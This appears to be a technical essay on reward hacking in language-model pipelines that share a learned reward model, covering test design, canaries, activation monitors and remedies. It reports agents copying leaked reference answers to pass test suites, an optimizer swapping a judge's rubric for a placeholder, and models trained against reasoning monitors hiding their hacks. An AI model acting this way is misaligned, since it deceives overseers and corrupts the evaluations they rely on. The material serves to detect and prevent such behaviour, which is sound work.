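Interactions are harder to measure than single effects because they combine a larger number of noisy averages. If every combination gets $n$ independent ratings with standard deviation $\sigma$, each average has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. These variances add whether the averages are added or subtracted. The effect of one component is the difference between two averages, so its variance is $2\sigma^2/n$. A two-way interaction combines four averages and has a variance of $4\sigma^2/n$, while the three-way interaction combines eight and has a variance of $8\sigma^2/n$.

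If raters pass or fail each answer and about half pass, the standard deviation σ is about 0.5. An effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error to have an 80 percent chance of being detected at the usual 5 percent significance level.

| Effect to detect | Ratings per combination | Combinations | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component, 10 points | 392 | 2 | 784 |
| Two-way interaction, 10 points | 784 | 4 | 3,136 |
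| Two-way interaction, 5 points | 3,136 | 4 | 12,544 |
| Three-way interaction, 10 points | 1,568 | 8 | 12,544 |

Detecting an interaction as large as a single effect takes four times as many ratings in total as detecting the single effect, and detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times as many. Severe damage takes far fewer ratings to detect. About 17 per combination would be enough for an interaction of −0.68, like the one in the five-answer system.

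The published experiments are small by this standard. GopherCite's interaction on Natural Questions was about −16 points, measured on 115 questions. If the four pass rates were independent, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 17 points, so the interval would just include zero.

If every combination is tested on the same questions, the experimenter can calculate the interaction for each question and then average the results, so a question that is hard for every combination doesn't add noise. If ratings of different combinations on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the number of questions needed. Single effects get the same reduction, so interactions still take more questions to measure.

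Averaging the generator–reranker interaction over both versions of the rewriter also halves the number of ratings needed per combination, but it obscures any three-way effect. In the five-answer system, it would average interactions of −0.68 and −0.52.

A developer without the resources for any of this can still compare the full combination with its best single component. That takes only two sets of answers, although detecting a 5-point drop still requires about 1,570 ratings per set if the ratings are independent.

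### What counts as an independent measure

A good experiment needs both new inputs and a new judge, because they catch different errors. Wahi points out that scoring new inputs with the same judge can reveal that a system has memorized its test cases, but can miss a shortcut that works on that judge for any input. Scoring the old inputs with a different judge can reveal the shortcut but miss the memorization.

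A second reward model trained on the same preferences is a poor substitute for human raters. Suppose sixteen answers are equally good, and the first reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The winner of best-of-16 then scores 1.77 points too high on average. A second model with unrelated errors would correctly show no gain. If its errors are equally large but have a correlation of 0.5 with the first model's, it would show a false gain of 0.88 points. Training the second model from a different random starting point doesn't solve this, because both models still learn from the same data, including the annotators' preference for confident answers.

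A general-purpose language model may be more independent, but it has its own preferences. *Style Outweighs Substance* finds that the preferences of language-model judges do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. In Wahi's production tests, a judge gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that had passwords written into it and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as "defensive". The judge had found the relevant code but misjudged it, so telling it to read more carefully would probably not have helped.

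Agreement with experts on a small sample can also overstate how good a judge is. Wahi tuned a code-quality judge's instructions on 15 software directories until its scores exactly matched human scores 80 percent of the time. On the full set of 54 directories, the same judge matched the reference scores 51.9 percent of the time. Another model had supplied most of those reference scores, so the lower figure only partly measures agreement with people.

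An automatic judge that is accurate on ordinary answers can be inaccurate on optimized ones. In the five-answer system, the proxy's average error is only 0.05 on the untuned system's answers, because it badly overvalues just two rare replies. Once the generator and reranker have both been tuned, those replies make up 91 percent of the output and the average error is 0.60, even though the proxy is unchanged. Experimenters should therefore compare any automatic judge with experts on answers from the fully tuned system, including those with the highest proxy scores.

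### Frozen test sets

A test set stays independent only if its results don't influence the tuning. In the prompt-optimization system that Wahi describes, a program splits the cases into training and held-out sets at the start and keeps the split fixed. The language models that diagnose failures and write new prompts receive only training cases. The coordinating program receives a single pass rate from the held-out cases, with no details of what failed. If the training score rises but the held-out score doesn't, this triggers an overfitting warning.

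On Wahi's largest suite, scores rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers the similarity unlikely to be a coincidence, but the held-out gain is only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could move the result by one. Most of the other held-out sets had four to eight cases, enough to detect only a large failure.

Even a single score leaks information about the test set if developers repeatedly use it to decide which version to keep or when to stop. Wahi therefore recommends a final test set that nobody uses until the end. The risk is greater with three components, because three teams may each choose their best version using the same supposedly independent scores, which would partly tune the combined system to the test.

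### Warning signs in a running system

Few developers can afford thousands of expert ratings after every update, but a running system also provides cheaper signs of problems. Each sign reveals only some exploits.

The most useful sign is a proxy reward that rises while audits of randomly chosen answers show no improvement. In the five-answer system, the proxy exceeds the true reward by 0.09 with only the tuned generator, 0.10 with only the reranker, and 0.58 with both. A reward model's raw scores have no natural zero, so their gap from human grades can't be interpreted by itself. Wahi cautions that the gap also depends on the units of the two scores, so a developer first has to put them on a common scale and should track the change from the untuned system's gap.

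A proxy gain can come from the software around the judge. In an early prototype that Wahi describes, an optimizer replaced a judge's grading rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's output and silently entered a grade of 3 out of 5 for everything. Since 3 was closer to the typical human grade than the judge's real scores had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the placeholder. A person found the problem during an audit.

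A developer can measure drift after each component by counting simple features, such as length, hedging, set phrases and citations, in the rewritten question, all the candidates and the winner. To see what training has changed, the developer can compare the candidates with those of the untuned generator on the same rewritten questions. Comparing the winner with the average candidate shows what the reranker favors. In the earlier example, 10 percent of the candidates cited an invented guideline, but 81 percent of the winners did. Checking only the candidates or only the winners would not have shown how much each component contributed.

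Developers can also use these records to predict the effect of further optimization before tuning anything. Under exponential weighting, a little more optimization makes a feature more common if it covaries positively with the proxy reward among the current answers. If half the candidates are confident and they score 0.4 points higher on average, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.1. Increasing the optimization strength by 0.2 would then raise the share of confident answers by about two percentage points. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during RL.

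Drift alone doesn't prove harm. For example, answers about drug interactions may get longer because they now mention interactions that earlier answers left out. A developer who sees a feature becoming more common still has to find out whether people value it.

**Disagreement among reward models.** Several reward models can score both the winners and a random sample of candidates. If they disagree much more about the winners, the reranker may be choosing answers that only one model wrongly scores highly. However, agreement doesn't show that the answers are sound. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested tended to score a wrong answer higher when it wasn't hedged, so all five could give the same confident mistake a high score.

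The spread of scores within a pool is also worth recording. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that late in RL, as answers to the same question become more alike, a reward model often gives them nearly identical scores. When the scores differ so little, the reranker's proxy gain shrinks. This may be harmless saturation, but in the five-answer system the reranker still did serious damage with a reduced proxy gain, so a narrow spread is a reason to audit the winning answers.

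### Canaries

A canary is a test item that a system should fail if it isn't cheating, so a pass is a warning sign. Wahi discovered the value of canaries by accident. One case in a suite of 47 contract reviews had a faulty reference answer, which required the system to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a serious violation. No sensible analysis would do that, yet some runs passed all 47 cases because the agents had found saved result files containing the reference answers and copied them. When Wahi removed the files and the agents' tools, the score fell to 68.1 percent. Across six suites, the cheating runs all scored 100 percent, while the clean runs scored between 35.3 and 88.9 percent.

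Wahi then planted such cases deliberately. Over about fifty rounds of prompt optimization, the system's automatic checks rejected or reversed thirteen changes, only one of them because of a canary. Six had a language-model reviewer's approval but lowered the measured pass rate, in one suite from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. At least two rejections were arguably false alarms, because the changes added more examples than a check allowed but no more than the optimizer's own instructions permitted. These counts don't give a hit rate, because nobody knows how many bad changes got through.

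A canary with a wrong reference answer detects leaked answers but not a shared preference for confidence, which an assistant can exploit without seeing any reference. For the ibuprofen assistant, a more suitable question would ask about a made-up brand of blood pressure tablet. The assistant should reply that it can't identify the tablet. Any firm recommendation is a fault, which a program or a quick reading can detect. Running a hundred such questions through all eight combinations would show which components make unfounded confidence more common, and whether two together increase it more than either alone.

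*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that work on the command line. Its tasks contain planted shortcuts, and a program detects when an agent takes one, so the count doesn't depend on human inspection or a language-model judge. Planted shortcuts measure how readily a system takes exploits that the designers thought of, which may differ from the exploits that matter in a particular reward model.

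Wahi recommends keeping canaries out of the main score and treating a passed canary as a reason to investigate, not proof of an exploit, since an ambiguous item or a bug can also cause a pass. A selective exploit may not trigger any canaries, so an absence of alarms is weak evidence of safety.

### Stress tests for the evaluator

A developer can stress-test the reward model to find errors before any component exploits them. A stress test changes an answer in a way that should have a known effect on its score, then checks whether the score responds correctly. For example, adding a hedge to a wrong answer should not lower its score. Both Fein and colleagues and Bharadwaj and colleagues measured errors this way.

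For a combined system, these tests work best on its own winning answers. Suppose the assistant's winners often begin with "According to current clinical guidelines". The developer deletes the phrase from a few hundred of them, changes nothing else, and rescores them. If the average score falls by half a point while pharmacists rate the two versions equally, the phrase is an exploit. Repeating the test on answers from each of the eight combinations shows in which ones the exploit became common.

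The developer can check for overoptimization by scoring the final answer against both the rewritten question and the original. In the earlier example, the answer to "What is ibuprofen used for?" scored 0.9 against the rewritten question. A much lower score against the user's original question would suggest that the rewriter had changed the task. The developer can also score the answer against an unrelated question. If the reward model gives it nearly the same score, that score may depend little on the question.

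The scoring software needs testing too. An empty answer, a malformed one and a string of nonsense should all get low scores or cause a visible error. A test like that would have caught the silent grade of 3 in Wahi's prototype before the optimizer found it. These tests take little effort, but, like canaries, they only cover features that a developer already suspects or has noticed in the drift records.

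### Signals inside the generator

Some exploits leave few traces in the text, so researchers have also looked at the generator's internal activity. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, training one version of each on ordinary instructions and another on examples of gaming an evaluation. As the models wrote, the researchers recorded their *hidden states*, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. They converted these into a smaller set of features and trained simple classifiers to tell the two versions apart. The monitor averages the classifiers' estimates over all words and layers and raises an alarm if the average reaches 50 percent.

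The researchers then tested the monitor on models whose training data contained 5 to 90 percent gaming examples, none of which it had seen. They compared its alarms with GPT-4o's verdicts on the finished answers, using F1, the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that were right and the share of gaming answers caught. F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 across these mixed models, with the lowest value from the Llama model trained on 5 percent gaming examples. On models trained only on gaming examples, it ranged from 0.78 to 0.96.

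A monitor with an F1 of 0.9 can still raise too many false alarms to be practical. Suppose it catches 90 percent of gaming answers and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its F1 is 0.9. But if only 1 percent of an assistant's answers are gaming, the monitor will raise 90 correct alarms and 990 false ones per 10,000 answers, so only one alarm in twelve is correct.

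The classifiers may also have learned to detect something broader than gaming. Their training labels recorded which version of the model produced the text, not whether a particular answer involved gaming, so the classifiers could partly be detecting the effects of the fine-tuning data. A generator that slowly learns to sound confident during RL may not show the same signs. GPT-4o's verdicts are also an imperfect standard.

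Hidden states can reveal changes in the generator, but a reranker doesn't alter them because it only chooses among finished answers. A developer could still compare the monitor's average score on the chosen answers with its average on all candidates. If the chosen answers score higher, the reranker is favoring whatever the monitor detects. Huang and colleagues provide some reason to expect hidden states to contain useful information. They found that a generator's hidden states were more alike for pairs of answers with the same preference label than for pairs with different labels, and that this difference grew in deeper layers. However, they used the hidden states to update the reward model during training, so their result doesn't show how often a monitor would detect overoptimization.

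### When the detector becomes a target

A detector becomes less useful once a component trains against it. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzed a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with it in the solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end.

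Someone monitoring only the reasoning could have concluded that the model was hacking less. If hacks increased in proportion to those solution features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number of unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, so direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop.

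The problem extends beyond written reasoning. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that models learned to evade even accurate monitors during training, while simulated monitors with purely random errors remained more effective.

A system with several components can end up optimizing against a detector even if no one adds the detector to a reward. In the earlier example of invented guidelines, suppose that before the reranker chooses, a detector removes 90 percent of the candidates that cite one. Each of the sixteen candidates then has a 1 percent chance of containing an invented guideline that the detector misses, and the share of winners that contain one falls from 81 to 15 percent. But running the same detector on the winners would find nothing, because the remaining cases are the ones it misses. If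 the developer later trains the generator on those winners, the generator will learn the invented guidelines that get past the detector.

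## What limits the damage?

If tuned components harm each other, a developer can optimize less in total, give the components different reward models, train the generator to account for the reranker's selection, or correct the reward model. Researchers have tested nearly all of these remedies on one component at a time, and they appear to have published no tests on a rewriter, generator and reranker that share a learned reward.

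| Remedy | What it changes | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the whole system's drift | Total optimization | No direct test |
| Choosing *n* from rated answers | The reranker's strength | A reranker, with a generator not tuned by RL |
| Penalty for atypical answers | The reranker's scores | A reranker alone |
| Separate reward models | Which errors each component can exploit | A generator alone |
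| Ensembles of reward models | Errors in the shared score | A generator and a reranker, separately |
| Robust optimization | The training objective | One policy in simulated environments |
| Training for later selection | The generator's objective | A generator and selection together, mainly with unit tests as the score |
| New comparisons for the reward model | The reward model | A generator alone, with simulated raters |
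| Penalties written during training | The generator's reward | A generator alone |

### Choose the number of candidates last

Lowering *n* is the cheapest way to optimize less, since it requires no retraining. The developer should choose *n* after the rewriter and generator are final, because the best value depends on how far they have already moved the answers. The five-answer system shows how much this can matter:

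| Strength of the generator's training | Best *n* | True reward at best *n* | True reward at *n* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.553 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.659 | 0.352 |

A developer who chose eight candidates for the untuned generator and kept that number would lose nearly half the true reward after the strongest training. Choosing the number of candidates, *n*, last avoids that loss, but in this example it still does no better than reranking alone.

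Khalaf and colleagues offer a procedure for choosing *n*, called HedgeTune. The developer samples answers from the generator and gets both a proxy score and a true rating for each. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles to estimate $r(u)$, the average true reward at each percentile. It then finds the *n* at which the derivative $V'(n)$ is zero and rounds it to a whole number. The developer calibrates once, and reranking afterward takes no more compute than before.

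The same procedure can tune soft best-of-n at a fixed *n*. Soft best-of-n favors higher-scoring candidates but doesn't always pick the highest. The best setting is where the true reward and the proxy percentile have zero covariance among the selected answers. The same kind of test shows whether further exponential weighting helps.

In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the true reward fall as the proxy rose among the top-scoring 5 percent. With about 50 or more candidates, calibrated soft best-of-n produced about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained proxies on comparisons from a gold reward model, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Calibration set selection at the peak in true reward and avoided the decline after it. When a proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, it was best not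 to select at all.

The generator in these tests had not been through RL, but a developer can also run the procedure on candidates from the finished rewriter and generator. The solver assumes that the curve has a single peak, which isn't always true, so it is worth plotting the whole curve.

Most of the effort goes into collecting true ratings, which have to come from a source that doesn't share the reward model's errors. Most of the rated answers also need to be near the top of the ranking. With 64 candidates, half of all winners come from the top 1.1 percent of answers, and a random sample of 1,000 answers would include only about 11 of those. The developer can rate extra answers from the top and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

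A reranker can also penalize unusual answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, and the reranker subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the proxy score. On school mathematics problems with 512 candidates, this raised accuracy from 71.5 to 81.1 percent. On a set of harder reasoning tasks that the network had not seen in training, accuracy rose from 1.7 to 11.0 percent. Ranking by the prediction error alone reached 22.1 percent on those tasks, so including the proxy score evidently made the selection worse. The method adds about as much computation as scoring each answer a second time.

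Penalizing atypical answers is a problem in a combined system because what counts as typical depends on the generator. If the network learns from a tuned generator's answers, it won't penalize an exploit that RL has made common. Training on the untuned system's answers avoids this, but the network will then also penalize real improvements that the untuned system rarely produced.

### Why one drift budget is hard to divide

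Limiting each component separately does not limit the system as a whole, so the natural choice is to limit the distance between its final answers and those of the original untuned system. Aouad and colleagues found that this limit should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. It is harder to decide how to divide the allowed distance among the components.

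In the simple model where every component raises the same score, a budget of 8 nats for the whole system allows each of $k$ equal components only $8/k^2$ nats, or about 0.9 nats each with three components.

Even this rule fails for components of different kinds. A prompt search or RL can use many nats on changes that hardly matter, while a reranker uses few even when it does serious harm. Any division would therefore reflect how each method uses nats and be a poor guide to the risk.

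Measuring the final distance avoids the division, but it is difficult because the probability of a final answer depends on every rewrite that could have led to it and on the other candidates in the pool. More practically, the developer could limit the rise in the whole system's proxy reward by rating answers at several stages of tuning and stopping near the level where the ratings peak. Gao and colleagues found that proxy score is a better basis than KL for comparing methods, which supports this approach, but nobody appears to have tested it on a combined system.

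Some evidence supports measuring the KL penalty from the original model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RL, each with a new reward model. When each round continued from the previous round's generator and measured its penalty from there, the KL divergence accumulated. Generators that had overoptimized early rarely recovered, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable. Ackermann and colleagues, by contrast, got better summaries by resetting the penalty's reference point during training. Their setup differed in many ways, and neither experiment included a reranker.

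### Give the components different reward models

If the reranker uses a different reward model from the generator, an answer that exploits one model's errors also has to score well on the other. The best reward model for reranking may also be a poor choice for training the generator, because reranking only requires the right order, while RL also requires scores that differ enough among the answers the generator is likely to write.

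Suppose two reward models both rank the good reply to the ibuprofen question above the bad reply, the first by 1.1 points and the second by 0.01. Best-of-2 returns the good reply 75 percent of the time with either model. RL with $\beta = 1$ also reaches 75 percent with the first model, but only 50.25 percent with the second. Scaling up the second model's scores would fix this case, but scaling would not fix a model whose large score differences are all between answers the generator hardly ever writes.

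*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that when a reward model's scores for a generator's answers have low variance, RL raises both the proxy and the true reward slowly, however accurately the reward model ranks the answers. The paper tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models on a common scale. One reward model ranked every pair correctly, but its scores varied little, and it raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models whose scores varied more. During the first two passes through the data, training on one of the proxies worked better than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from proxies leveled off sooner than those from the true reward and could reverse.

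The best reward model also differed from one language model to another, so a developer who replaces the generator should not assume the old reward model is still the right one for training the new generator. For the reranker, accuracy on the tuned generator's answers matters more than the spread of scores.

The benefit of separation depends on how many errors the two models share. The table below extends the five-answer system, using a generator trained at strength 5 and best-of-8 reranking.

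| Reranker's reward model | True reward |
|---|---|
| Same as the generator's | 0.352 |
| Correct, except that it still puts answer *e* first | 0.651 |
| Ranks all five answers correctly | 0.899 |
| No reranker | 0.659 |

One shared error about a rare answer is enough to cancel the reranker's entire benefit, because training has already made that answer nine times as common.

If the gain follows $\sqrt{\log M}$, splitting 300,000 comparisons so that each of the two models trains on its own 150,000 lowers the gain by only about 3 percent. But if the same annotators labeled both halves, both models can learn the same bias toward confident answers. Using different annotators, such as pharmacists for medical questions, would do more to make the models' errors differ, but would cost more.

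### Combine several reward models into one score

An ensemble keeps a single shared score but calculates it from several reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the models' scores in three ways: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. With best-of-n, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30 percent over a single model, and by about 75 percent when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the last two methods, which are more cautious, the gold score did not decline even with 12,500 candidates.

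With PPO, the cautious scores reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested two kinds of reward-model ensemble on human preference data, with less hopeful results. Members of the first kind differed only in the final training stage, while members of the second also came from separate pretraining runs. In best-of-n summarization, summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat the original generator's 85.3 percent of the time, according to a larger reward model. The first kind of ensemble raised this to 87.3 percent and the second to 90 percent. In RL, even the second kind did not stop several exploits. Summaries doubled in length, and lists appeared in roughly half of the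 tuned assistant's answers, compared with about 8 percent of the preferred answers in the training data.

Averaging over models, like averaging over questions in a prompt search, reduces random errors but leaves shared ones. Suppose all five models learned the same bonus for confidence from the same data. Subtracting the variance wouldn't remove the bonus, because it is the same in every model, and taking the lowest score wouldn't either, because every score includes it. In a combined system, the rewriter, generator and reranker would all still optimize for that bonus.

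Ensembles also need more computation than a single model, especially when a reranker scores many candidates. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less, such as one shared network with several scoring heads, or a single model with averaged parameters. But heads that share a network have even more in common than separate models do.

### Plan for the worst plausible reward

An ensemble protects against errors on which its members disagree. Robust optimization instead considers every true reward that is consistent with what the developer knows. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation $\rho$ under the original system. They then train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst such reward. Their theorem guarantees that the gain in true reward is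 at least

$$\sigma\left[\rho z - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - z^2}\right]$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the original system, and $z$ is the proxy gain measured in the proxy's own standard deviations. The distance $\chi^2$ is the sum of (new probability)² / (old probability) over all answers, minus 1. It grows very quickly when a rare answer becomes common.

A developer relying on this guarantee would have left the reranker out of the five-answer system, without having to rate any of the tuned system's answers. On the untuned answers, the correlation is 0.93, which most developers would consider excellent. For the generator trained at strength 5, the formula guarantees a true reward of at least 0.632, and the actual value is 0.659. Adding best-of-8 lowers the guarantee to 0.294, below the untuned system's 0.309, and the actual value falls to 0.352.

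$\chi^2$ is also much more sensitive than KL divergence to large increases in the probability of rare answers. Raising a one-in-a-million answer to 1 percent of the output adds only 0.08 nats of KL divergence, but it adds 100 to $\chi^2$. However, estimating $\chi^2$ requires the original probabilities of rare answers, which are hard to obtain for a whole system. If the optimized system produces an answer that the original never could, the formula gives no guarantee. The method outperformed an earlier one on worst-case reward in five simulated environments, each with a single policy, but these tests did not involve language models with learned preference rewards.

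### Train the generator for the selection that follows

Training for max@k can preserve the variety that ordinary RL removes, because it rewards the generator for the best answer in a group of $k$ answers. Bagirov and colleagues credit each sampled answer with the highest reward in every group that contains it.

Suppose three answers have rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and $k$ is 2. The best rewards in the three possible pairs are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The first two answers each belong to one pair worth 0.5 and one worth 0.9, so they get equal credit, and only the top answer gets more. Training therefore doesn't favor the 0.5 answer over the 0.2 one, as ordinary RL would, so the generator can keep producing unusual solutions.

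The method raised max@128 on all five programming test sets. The score rose from 0.619 to 0.710 on a set of basic Python problems and from 0.226 to 0.255 on competition problems from Codeforces. Training needs at least as many answers to each problem as the group size, and the final system still has to generate the full pool.

These gains came from unit tests, where a higher score means that a program passes more tests. With a flawed reward model, the same objective could increase the damage. If the 0.9 answer scores highest because it cites an invented guideline, it is the only one of the three that gets extra credit. The generator also needs to produce such answers only occasionally, because the reranker will select them. The restored variety therefore helps only to the extent that the answers the reward model ranks highest are actually good.

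*InfAlign* (2024) trains a generator for a known selection procedure using a learned reward. For each prompt, it converts an answer's score to its rank among the original model's answers, then adjusts the result to suit the procedure. The paper reports that converting scores to ranks reduces reward hacking. Ranks limit the influence of a single absurdly high score, which addresses the danger of heavy-tailed errors, but they leave the order unchanged, so an answer that the reward model wrongly puts first stays first.

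### Correct the reward model as the system changes

None of the remedies so far corrects the reward model's errors. New human comparisons can correct some of them, if they include the answers that score too high because of those errors. In the five-answer system, 1,000 random pairs from the untuned version would contain fewer than two that compare the good answer *c* with answer *e*. The same number from the trained generator with best-of-8 would contain about 57. Comparisons should therefore come from the full pipeline, including the answers the reranker selects.

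The old comparisons are still needed. The combined system almost never returns answers *a* or *b*, so a reward model trained only on its outputs would have little evidence that *a* is bad. Wolf and colleagues found results consistent with this when they collected new comparisons after each round of RL, using a gold reward model in place of human raters. Training on all the comparisons so far worked better than training on only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Averaging the old and new reward models worked less well than pooling the data, at least with their smallest models.

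After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the generator had moved about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive at such distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The largest generator in the main experiments had only 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for current models.

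Updating the reward model can also make the system's exploits harder to detect. Wang and colleagues warn that a generator and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they settle on a less visible form of reward hacking. They conclude that human preference data from outside the system is still necessary.

A faster alternative is to penalize exploits as they appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Dynalize, in which a language model examines 32 of the generator's answers every five training steps. When it finds an undesirable pattern that the reward model seems to favor, it adds a penalty for that pattern to a list. A smaller model checks every new answer for the listed patterns, and the answer loses half a point for each one found. Penalties that no longer apply drop off the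 list.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model for clinical counseling and for creative writing. They scored it on outside benchmarks, averaging over the later part of training:

| Training | Counseling benchmark | Writing benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.39 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.84 | 60.8 |

The penalties also raised the peak score, which stopping early could not have done. Without them, about 60 percent of counseling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

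The researchers also retrained the counseling reward model on the exploits that Dynalize found. The penalties still helped, but the generator learned to exploit the new model too, so correcting known errors doesn't remove the need to look for new ones.

The penalties depend on what the examining model detects, and the "Okay" habit kept growing until a penalty targeted it. The generator also trains against the examining model, so it may learn variants that the model misses. Baldo and colleagues tested only a generator. In a combined system, the examining model should also check the answers the reranker selects, where exploits can be far more common. The reranker would need to apply the penalties too, or it would keep selecting answers that the penalties were meant to discourage.

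### Keep the original question and some checks out of reach

Scoring answers against the user's original question keeps the rewriter from changing the task and adds almost no overhead. However, none of the experiments described earlier compared it with scoring against the rewritten question. It doesn't correct the reward's bias toward confidence, so a confident answer to the original question still scores too highly. It can also undervalue a useful rewrite, such as when the user's question was ambiguous and the rewrite resolved the ambiguity correctly.

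A check that no component trains on can catch errors the reward model misses. For the ibuprofen assistant, a program could look up every cited guideline in a medical database. The check's position in the pipeline matters. In the earlier example, a detector that catches 90 percent of invented guidelines filtered the candidates before reranking, but 15 percent of the returned answers still contained an invented guideline.

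Suppose the detector instead checks only the reranker's winner, and if the winner fails, the system returns a random candidate that passes. The share of answers with an invented guideline falls to about 9 percent. But nearly three quarters of the answers are now random candidates, so most users lose the benefit of reranking. The developer could also conclude from such a high fallback rate that the reward model needs correcting before the reranker is used again.
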